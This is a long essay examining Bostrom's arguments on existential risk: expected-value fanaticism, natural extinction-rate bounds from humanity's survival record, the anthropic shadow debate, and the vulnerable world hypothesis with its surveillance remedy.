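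Some people expect groups with high birth rates to reverse the decline, or technology to make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that children often don't copy their parents' family size, and that washing machines and fertility treatment have not stopped the decline so far. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population in 2200, but much weaker evidence for the calculation's assumption that no culture, policy or invention will change the trend over the next two thousand years.

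Bostrom's largest estimates also concern minds on computers, and human birth rates are a poor guide to how fast those would multiply. Thorstad accepts that digital minds designed to value expansion might fill far more of the available space than humans would. He points out the uncomfortable consequence that someone who cares about the number of future lives might then put the safety of digital minds ahead of human safety.

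### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If Bostrom's 10^52 lives have a 1% chance of being possible, a 10^-41 change in existential risk is worth as much as a billion lives. Nobody could tell whether an action raised or lowered the risk by that amount. Yet by the fourth premise, a person who knew that an action would lower it by slightly more than that should take the action rather than save a billion people. Philosophers call this willingness to sacrifice almost anything for a tiny chance of a vast gain "fanaticism", and many take it as a sign that expected value reasoning has gone wrong.

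One response to this objection is to leave out the largest numbers. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the matter typically put this century's total existential risk at 10% to 20%, though he says these figures rely heavily on subjective judgement. If they are roughly right, a worldwide effort might reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, and one can think that worthwhile without holding an unusual theory of probability. The objection is stronger when a single donor hopes to change the risk by one part in a trillion.

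Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, raises a more basic problem, which is that the future may have no expected value at all. His example is the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prizes grow with the number of tosses and alternate between gains and losses. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the game's terms depends on the order in which they are added, and any total can be reached by choosing the right order. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any choice that has some chance of leading to it.

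Wilkinson argues that the far future plausibly has a similar structure, because the probability of more extreme outcomes, both good and bad, may not fall fast enough to offset their size. Someone who ranks actions only by their expected total value could then never say that one was better than another, even when comparing a rescue with a massacre. Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of expected value theory might solve the problem. Until people agree on one, Bostrom's sums are reliable only if they leave out the most extreme possibilities, and leaving those out needs some justification.

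### People alive now

People who hold a person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now, reject the second premise. On that view, Parfit's second war is worse than his first by 80 million deaths, and most people are right that the difference between peace and the first war is bigger than the difference between the two wars.

Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people alive. Reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average, and reducing it by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save 80. *High risk, low reward* acknowledges that some protective measures may be cheap enough to be justified by their benefits to living people alone. Bostrom's 2026 paper also counts the extra years of life that advanced technology might give these people.

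A person-affecting view can't easily support the category of existential risk as a whole. If technological progress stopped forever in 2300 and life remained comfortable, nobody alive today would lose anything, though Bostrom would call this outcome an existential catastrophe.

In the FAQ, Bostrom asks whether people should help those in need now instead of reducing existential risk. He says the easy answer, which may also be the correct one, is to do both. He claims only that reducing existential risk by permissible means is the dominant priority under certain moral assumptions, which many people accept and many others don't.

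### If the future might be bad

All these calculations assume that future lives will be worth living on average. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) examines what follows if nobody can know that. If a good far future and an equally bad one are equally likely, the far future's expected value is zero. Preventing extinction is then worth only the present lives it saves, and some global health charities do more good for the money. In support, the paper cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts falls towards chance about five years ahead.

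People can have some idea whether future events will be good even if they can't predict them. A dinner guest may not know what a friend will cook but can still expect to enjoy it, because the friend is trying to please. Similarly, people generally try to improve their own lives, which is some reason to expect those lives to go well. There is much less reason to expect this for animals, or for digital minds that belong to somebody else.

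*Beyond Existential Risk* describes how humanity's survival could have negative expected value. Suppose goodness has an upper limit, so that a happy civilisation in one solar system is already about as good as a future can be, but suffering has no lower limit. Humanity might eventually reach about 10^22 star systems. If there were more than a one in 10^22 chance that someone would devote all of them to producing misery, that risk would outweigh all the good futures. The paper uses this to argue against limits on goodness, which are one way to avoid fanaticism. In the online discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, one commenter doubts that such suffering is likely, because people whose lives were that bad could end them, but makes an exception for suffering created to threaten others. Victims who had no control over their own lives would be another exception.

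Bostrom's best answer to such doubts is that humanity should keep its options open. If people today don't know what would make the future good, he argues, they should try to leave the question to successors who are wiser, better informed and able to act on what they learn. Extinction rules that out. But survival helps only if those successors would use their power well. If a dictator is about to take permanent control of the world, for example, humanity has very few options left to preserve.

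### How good a surviving future would be

Maxipok treats all outcomes that avoid existential catastrophe as equally good. William MacAskill and his colleagues think this leaves out most of what people could improve. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the future's expected value as the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century ("Surviving") multiplied by the future's expected value if that loss is avoided ("Flourishing").

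MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) gives an example close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but a surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future the best feasible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. MacAskill concedes that improving surviving futures may be much harder, so he claims only that the two aims have similar priority.

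The comparison is less damaging to Bostrom than it looks. If a surviving future achieves a tenth of its potential and nobody can fix it, Bostrom would probably call that a flawed realization, which he classes as an existential catastrophe. Some of the 72% therefore comes from preventing outcomes he already counts as existential catastrophes.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, deals with smaller losses too. It divides the effect of an action into two parts:

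Change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 1 means with the action, and 0 means without it. Maxipok counts only the first part, which is the effect of the change in P. In the paper's example of an authoritarian world government that prevents bioterrorism, this part is a gain of 1%, while the second part, the effect of the change in K, is a loss of 5%.

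Ignoring the second part would do little harm if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might approach the ideal over time, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt it. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid arguments that could change his mind. Different groups might also settle different star systems and defend them indefinitely, so that the value of the whole depended on how much territory each group held. MacAskill and Assadi think some permanent arrangement is at least as likely this century as extinction, partly because AI systems could copy themselves exactly and enforce a constitution forever.

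Commenters on *Against Maxipok* reply that a rule of thumb can be useful despite counterexamples, and that critics need to offer a rule that works better in practice. One commenter adds that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should govern it. This is a good reason for governments to start with survival, but it does not help a government that must choose between a safer world and a freer one.

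### Reasons that do not depend on large numbers

Bostrom also gives reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that don't depend on counting future lives. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 proposed basing ethics in this area on a commitment to humanity's future as a vast shared project. The project includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope of a fairer society, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. Adams thinks people owe "some loyalty to this project of the human future". On this view, Parfit's second war differs from the first because it ends all of these undertakings, and that would be true even if humanity could expect only four more centuries.

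Adams also values continuity between the past and the future. If machines killed everyone and then built a happy civilisation with no interest in human history, Adams would have reason to regard this as a loss, even though it might be a better outcome judged only by the number of happy lives.

Bostrom also suggests that people may have a duty to look after what their ancestors passed down and to hand it on safely, so as not to be "the failing link in the chain of generations". Such a duty might rule out recklessness even if nobody owes anything to people who don't yet exist. He adds that most people alive now have strong preferences that a catastrophe would frustrate, that a majority would probably support protection against one after informed debate, and that many religious believers would think it wrong to destroy what God made. He argues that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one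 is no less wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

These reasons are harder to use in deciding how to divide money among causes. A person can be loyal to humanity's future and still think that feeding hungry people comes first, and neither Adams's argument nor the duty to ancestors specifies how much of one to give up for the other. The claim that existential risk should outweigh nearly every other good cause still depends on the estimates of how much would be lost.

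## Natural risks: what survival so far shows

Bostrom argues that nature is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, because humanity has already survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for hundreds of thousands of years. Humanity has no such record with engineered viruses or superintelligence, so the same argument does not apply to them.

### From survival to a probability

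Let m be the chance that natural causes kill everyone in a given year, and suppose that it stays the same from year to year. The chance that humanity survives for T years is then

P(survival) = e^(−mT)

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 every year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. The chance would be one in ten if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, and 82% if it were one in a million.

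Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this calculation to argue that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, those limits come to about 1 in 140 and 1 in 870. The method covers every natural hazard at once, including any that nobody has thought of. The limits get tighter if the record starts earlier:

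| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

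The last row is the least secure, though it looks the most reassuring. Several species of *Homo*, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, died out during those two million years. A genus can survive while most of its species disappear, so its survival is weaker evidence of how much danger any one species faces.

The percentages are also easy to misread. They give the chance of surviving if the risk had a certain value, not the chance that the risk has that value. To work out the second, a person needs a view of how likely each value was before looking at the record. Someone who started by treating every value of m as equally likely would end up 90% sure that it is below 1 in 87,000 a year, with an average estimate of 1 in 200,000 a year, or about 1 in 2,000 a century. Someone who started out convinced that the risk was high would need more evidence to reach the same conclusion.

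If the danger has varied over time, the calculation puts an upper limit only on its average. A hazard that grew sharply in the last few centuries could therefore be well above that limit today.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check their result against other species. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. Fossils suggest that a typical species in the human family lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. The mammal rate and the rate implied by these lifespans are both well below the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year. Humans are probably safer than most mammals, since they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

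### The hazards one by one

Researchers can also estimate how often particular disasters happen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected these figures in 2019:

| Event | Average interval in years | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km, older estimate | 1.1 million | 1 in 11,000 |
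| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km, newer estimate | 17,000 | 1 in 170 |
| Flood basalt (vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

These are the chances that the events happen, and humanity might survive any of them. A one-kilometre asteroid would probably not kill everyone. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once every 15 million years.

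The asteroid figures also don't account for what astronomers now know about individual asteroids. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), only about 50 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre remained undiscovered. Astronomers had found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres, but most of the undiscovered ones are far too small to cause human extinction. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) puts the number of known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes at 43,227.

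People may also be able to deflect an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. The European probe Hera arrived in November 2026 and photographed a crater that spans the asteroid's width. But a one-kilometre asteroid of the same density would be about 290 times as massive, so the test is much weaker evidence that people could deflect the asteroids that matter most here.

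Volcanoes are harder to dismiss. The newer estimate for large eruptions, one every 17,000 years, is slightly below the most cautious limit on all natural extinction risk, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it exceeds the limit. At that rate, humans have lived through about twelve such eruptions. If each had an even chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would be about 1 in 4,000, so eruptions of this size are probably much less deadly than that.

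The eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago was the largest of the past two million years. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) says that it may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people. Later evidence makes this less likely. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no volcanic winter in East Africa at the time, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes show no sign of a population crash either. A short, severe disaster followed by a quick recovery could still have gone undetected.

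Flood basalts are rare, but they are far larger than Toba, and geologists have linked several to mass extinctions. The chance of at least one flood basalt, larger asteroid impact or stellar explosion of either kind in a given century is about 1 in 47,000. Most of that comes from asteroids, and surveys have since lowered the asteroid risk.

### Why disease fits the argument least well

For most of the past 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups, and an infection could wipe out one group without reaching the next. Farming brought people into close contact with herds and led them to settle in larger communities. Trade and air travel then connected those communities.

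The survival record includes only a short period under these conditions. Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago. If only those years count, a yearly risk of 1 in 4,300, or about 1 in 43 per century, would still leave a one in ten chance of surviving them. Mass air travel is less than a hundred years old, and a risk of 1 in 43 per year would leave the same chance of surviving a full century.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that, given the older record, anyone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also think that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14. Under their strictest limit, the factor is 870. Nearly all of the risk would then come from the way people live now, so calling it natural would be misleading. Modern conditions also include vaccines and a much larger population, which make extinction less likely.

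Other natural hazards can lead to partly human-caused disasters in the same way. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

### Only survivors can look back

If a natural disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to calculate the odds of one. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening of Bostrom's 2002 book, uses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington to explain this problem. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If the net can't catch smaller fish, the catch is no evidence that the pond has none.

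Bostrom uses the term "observation selection effect" for a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where there is someone to observe it. He imagines asking intelligent beings on every inhabited planet whether intelligent life evolved there. They would all say yes, however rarely it evolves.

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom applied the same reasoning to human survival. Even if disasters wipe out life on most Earth-like planets, people should expect to find themselves on one of the exceptions. He therefore based his claim about technology on direct evidence about each hazard and left open whether the survival record also supported it. In 2013 he used the survival record, but added in a note that selection effects weaken this evidence to some extent.

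Ćirković and colleagues try to measure the bias. In an example with 1,000 planets like Earth, each planet has an even chance of a huge eruption in some period, and only one population in ten survives an eruption. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 have one that their population survives. Of these 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. The underestimate grows as the event gets deadlier, and for events that nobody survives, they say that people should have no confidence in estimates from history.

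"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the disasters that observers cannot find in their own past. It cites Earth's lack of very large recent craters as a possible sign of this shadow. But very large impacts are rare, so a short recent period would probably contain none even without a selection effect.

### Evidence from outside the shadow

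The bias matters most when estimates come from Earth's own history. Astronomers can count asteroids whether or not earlier ones hit the Earth, and can see how often stars explode in other galaxies. Ćirković and colleagues accept that such evidence reduces or avoids the problem. Their objection is therefore stronger for supervolcanoes, which researchers know mainly from the geological record, and for hazards nobody has identified.

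In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) estimate a limit on how often vacuum decay, the bubble of destruction on Bostrom's 2002 list, could strike. The bubble would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or see that it had destroyed somewhere else. If such bubbles were common, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this and a model of when habitable planets form, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that such events strike a given place less than once in a billion years.

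The first version of the argument applied this reasoning to other disasters. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that an asteroid or a supernova cannot sterilise a planet that doesn't exist yet. If a planet faces the same danger each year after it forms, one that formed late is just as likely to reach a given age as one that formed early, so the formation date is not evidence of how great the danger is. In their revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay. For some of the other disasters they use different evidence, such as the fact that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole.

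The revised argument is sound, but it limits only how common disasters that permanently sterilise a planet could be. Disasters that would kill every human but spare insects could be much more common.

### How long it takes to produce a scientist

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test whether selection effects could make their limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction too low. They suppose that early humans need some further step, such as language or science, before anyone can study the species' past. In their simplest model, this step has the same chance of happening each year. Even if the step takes billions of years on average, the limit of 1 in 87,000 weakens only to roughly 1 in 50,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

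The effect is small because frequent disasters leave a species little time to develop science. Suppose that a species typically lasts 1,000 years and needs a million to develop science. Hardly any species would succeed, and those that did would usually have taken only a few thousand years. Their scientists would therefore find a much shorter history behind them than human scientists do.

This answer fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to arise, because every species with scientists would then have a long history, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million (they give 200 million). For the objection to hold, the chance of science arising within 10,000 years would have to be even smaller, and they think nobody could be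 sure that it is.

They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This shows that the timing of such steps can vary, though early art came long before the ability to date fossils.

### Whether the shadow exists

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that evidence is no weaker if they could not have had different evidence.

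Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where nobody is in danger. Jill studies Earth's history and finds that people there have survived for a very long time with few eruptions. She could have found a dead planet, so she can reasonably conclude that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows. The only important difference is that he also knows he is Jack, which is not evidence about volcanoes.

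The mistake in the 5.5-fold correction is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that humanity has lived through eleven periods with one eruption, and that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. Compare two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period:

| | Chance of eruption 1 in 2 | Chance of eruption 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
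| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Ćirković and colleagues focus on the second row. If eruptions are common, any survivors will usually find one in their past, but there would almost certainly be no survivors. If we count both facts, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as if the eruptions had been harmless.

A 2022 forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar point about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers under a blue sky have unusually few catastrophes in their past, but once they know their history, the sky's colour gives them no further evidence about the danger.

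Thomas argues that the fishing net analogy misleads because people assume that the size of the net's holes has nothing to do with the fish. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. In the same way, the existence of people after 200,000 years is evidence that their world is fairly safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction leaves out this evidence by taking it for granted that humans lasted long enough to become scientists. Thomas's version includes it and arrives at the original limits.

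Thomas and Bostrom still disagree about what the evidence is. Thomas takes it to be that people have survived on Earth in particular. Bostrom reasons from the fact that observers exist somewhere, which would be true in a large enough universe even if nearly every planet were deadly. Thomas accepts that his analysis relies on a contested view of how people should reason about their own place in the world, an issue that also arises in the doomsday argument. But anyone who thinks the anthropic shadow is real has to explain why Jack and Jill should disagree about volcanoes when they have studied the same rocks.

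### How much reassurance is left

Bostrom's conclusion about natural extinction doesn't depend on that dispute. The limit stays at 1 in 870 per century if Thomas is right and otherwise rises to about 1 in 500, unless science takes an almost fixed time to develop. The direct evidence suggests a much lower figure for asteroids and exploding stars, but it is less reassuring about volcanoes. Humanity's long survival is also weak evidence that we are safe from a disease that spreads by air travel.

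The survival record is also evidence only about extinction, which is one kind of existential catastrophe. The people who survived Toba were hunter-gatherers, and their survival does not show that an industrial society could rebuild after an eruption of that size. On the newer estimate, the chance of an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres this century is 1 in 170. If one in a hundred such eruptions caused a permanent collapse, the existential risk would be 1 in 17,000, several times the chance of an asteroid wider than five kilometres hitting the Earth.

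## Technological risks: hazards with no record of survival

People have lived with volcanoes for at least 200,000 years. They have lived with nuclear weapons only since 1945, and nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence. Bostrom uses this difference to argue that technology now threatens humanity far more than nature does. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. New technologies create existential risks that did not exist before.
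2. Humanity's long survival is not evidence that these new risks are small.
3. As technology becomes more powerful, its possible effects grow, whether or not anyone intends them.
4. Particular technologies, such as advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence, appear to carry significant existential risks.
5. Natural existential risk over the next century is very small.
6. Most existential risk in the foreseeable future therefore comes from human activity, and most of the biggest risks come from possible future technologies.

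Few people would dispute the premise that technology creates new hazards. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, apart from a large asteroid or comet, humanity had probably faced no significant existential risk before the mid-twentieth century, and none that anyone could have done anything about. The argument's other premises need more support.

### What follows from having no record

Humanity has no record of surviving superintelligence. That removes one reason for a low estimate of the danger, but it doesn't supply a reason for a high one. Bostrom claims only that humanity's longevity offers "no strong prior grounds for confident optimism". Any case for a high estimate has to come from examining particular technologies.

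Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on a high estimate of technological risk, though, because it only compares that risk with natural risk. Humanity's survival record suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below about 1 in 870 per century. If technology carried a risk of just 1% per century, it would account for about 90% of the total. Someone who thinks humanity will very probably survive can therefore agree with Bostrom that most of the risk comes from technology.

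Some technologies do have a partial record of survival. Particle accelerators collide particles at enormous energies, but cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at higher energies, without destroying them. The record for nuclear weapons is too short to be very reassuring. By the formula used for natural extinction, an annual extinction risk of 1 in 35 would still leave a one in ten chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945.

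Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why nature's record is a poor guide to hazards that people design. His example is "ice-nine", a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. The fact that ice-nine has never formed by chance and frozen the oceans doesn't rule it out, because water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction have occurred, even over billions of years. Someone who understood water deeply could go straight to the dangerous arrangements. Nielsen doesn't think ice-nine is likely, but he uses it to illustrate that new weapons usually come from a search guided by understanding, which has never happened in nature.

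### Growing power, growing protection

Governments have clearly become more able to destroy things. The world had no nuclear weapons in 1944 and about 70,000 warheads in 1986. It is less clear that individuals' destructive power has grown. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that many people warn of small groups becoming more destructive, through means such as guns, germs and hacking, but that nobody has produced a data series showing it. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. On one index, an assault rifle and a nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

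This is a fair challenge to the claim that the trend already exists, but it is weaker evidence about the future, especially in biology. Unlike a bomb, which kills the people near it, a pathogen makes copies of itself, so a small group that released the right one would not need a support team to reach the rest of the world. The record of past attacks would contain no sign of this danger until somebody had made such a pathogen.

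Technology also protects people, and Bostrom's argument would fail if technology removed more risk than it added. To do that, it would have to protect people mainly from other technologies, because natural extinction risk is at most about a tenth of a percentage point per century. Eliminating all of that risk would not make up for one new technology with a 1% chance of killing everyone.

The evidence is mixed on whether defence can keep pace with attack. Bostrom expected genetic medicine to produce better cures and vaccines, but saw no guarantee that they would be enough. He was struck that the researchers who accidentally made a deadly mousepox virus soon published their work openly, and he could not see how anyone would contain dangerous results from open research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI, since developing it for defence may also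 help attackers. It cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. However, defenders are far more numerous and have far more money, because nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they have no way to uninvent a technology. They have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck, since nobody was being especially careful.

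Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard would want to keep his discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, dismissed physicists would wonder why, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Once people started blowing up cities, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, and might execute anyone who kept them. Bostrom calls that the optimistic version.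 In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and the destruction stops only when nobody can build a bomb any more. Survivors who rebuilt would face the same problem as soon as they could make glass and electricity again.

This story shows that a physical fact nobody chose made a large difference, but not that the urn contains a black ball. Nielsen imagines a planet with no free oxygen, where the sand is magnesium and fire is unknown. Its inhabitants would have to learn a good deal of chemistry before they had any reason to suspect that a little oxygen and a spark could set the whole surface alight. People on Earth could be similarly unaware of some danger, but that possibility isn't evidence that one exists.

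One can ask what the balls already drawn are worth as evidence. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for such cases. If every proportion of black balls seemed equally likely at the start, then after N safe draws

P(next ball is black) = 1/(N + 2)

P(next N balls are all safe) = (N + 1)/(2N + 1)

After a thousand safe inventions, the chance that the next one is black is 1 in 1,002, but the chance that the next thousand include at least one black one is about a half. A good record is therefore reassuring about the next invention, but much less so about all future ones. The calculation starts from the very pessimistic assumption that the first ball has an even chance of being black. It also treats all draws alike, while Bostrom thinks later inventions will be more powerful. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, notes that the implications depend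 on how one interprets the urn, including whether the balls' colours are independent of one another.

### The hypothesis and its types

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have widely varying motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

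"Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is well short of an existential catastrophe, since killing 15% of people today would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, and humanity would probably recover. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but mostly uses the weaker one, so someone can accept the hypothesis without believing that existential risk is high. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

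He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use devastating weapons | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | A great many people have reasons to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
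| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, so people cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into another form of matter |

The danger of a Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how much harm a weapon does and how easy it is to use. If a five-person team with some training needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions.

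The world may have come close to a Type 2a vulnerability during the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower could hide enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain much by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to attack before the other did. Bostrom expected nanotechnology to create stronger pressure to strike first than nuclear weapons had.

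Bostrom counts a case as Type 0 only if people would have gone ahead even had they all been cooperating, because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Even if the first atomic test had destroyed the atmosphere, it would have fit this category imperfectly, since the bomb's builders might have taken the risk only because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

### Surveillance as a remedy

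If one person in a million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, the world contains about 8,000 such people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He doubts that making people more peaceful would help much, and guesses that halving this group would reduce Type 1 risk, the danger from highly destructive weapons that are easy to use, by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let each user kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, a range of nearly four tenfold steps. Halving the number of attackers changes the toll by a factor of two, which covers only about 8% of that range if each step is equally likely to contain the true figure.

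He therefore concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require policing that can stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction. It would also require global governance strong enough to stop states from using devastating weapons and to make them all police their own citizens. Neither would help much with Type 0, where even people who cooperate perfectly decide to go ahead.

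Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He adds that governments might need to build it before any black ball appeared, because a dangerous method could spread online within days of its discovery. They could keep it on standby until then, though he admits that even this would make oppression more likely.

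Critics and defenders disagree about whether Bostrom recommends all this. In his summary for policymakers, he writes that a general defence against such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In his discussion, he says that he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a bad world government might never let a better one replace it.

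Bostrom says almost nothing more about these drawbacks, on the grounds that they are already well known. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects to this, and adds that basing policy on extreme cases is risky when other extreme cases support the opposite policy. The omission is serious by Bostrom's own standards, because he classes a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe. If the system prevented a 3% risk of devastation but created a 2% risk of permanent tyranny, it could easily do more harm than good, since humanity would probably recover from the devastation.

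*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent catastrophe. Cheap vaccines or masks might stop an engineered pandemic without it, and a government that watched everyone might not use its power to prevent pandemics. A commenter replies that a Type 1 technology, by definition, devastates civilisation unless something like surveillance stops it, so a virus that masks could defeat would not count. This rescues Bostrom's reasoning but makes it harder to apply, because nobody could know in advance that a technology was Type 1 without knowing that every other protective measure would fail. Another commenter defends Bostrom better by pointing out that an attacker needs to use a weapon only once, while people may need to keep a defence running everywhere, so inventing the defence at the same time as the weapon would not be enough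 to keep people safe.

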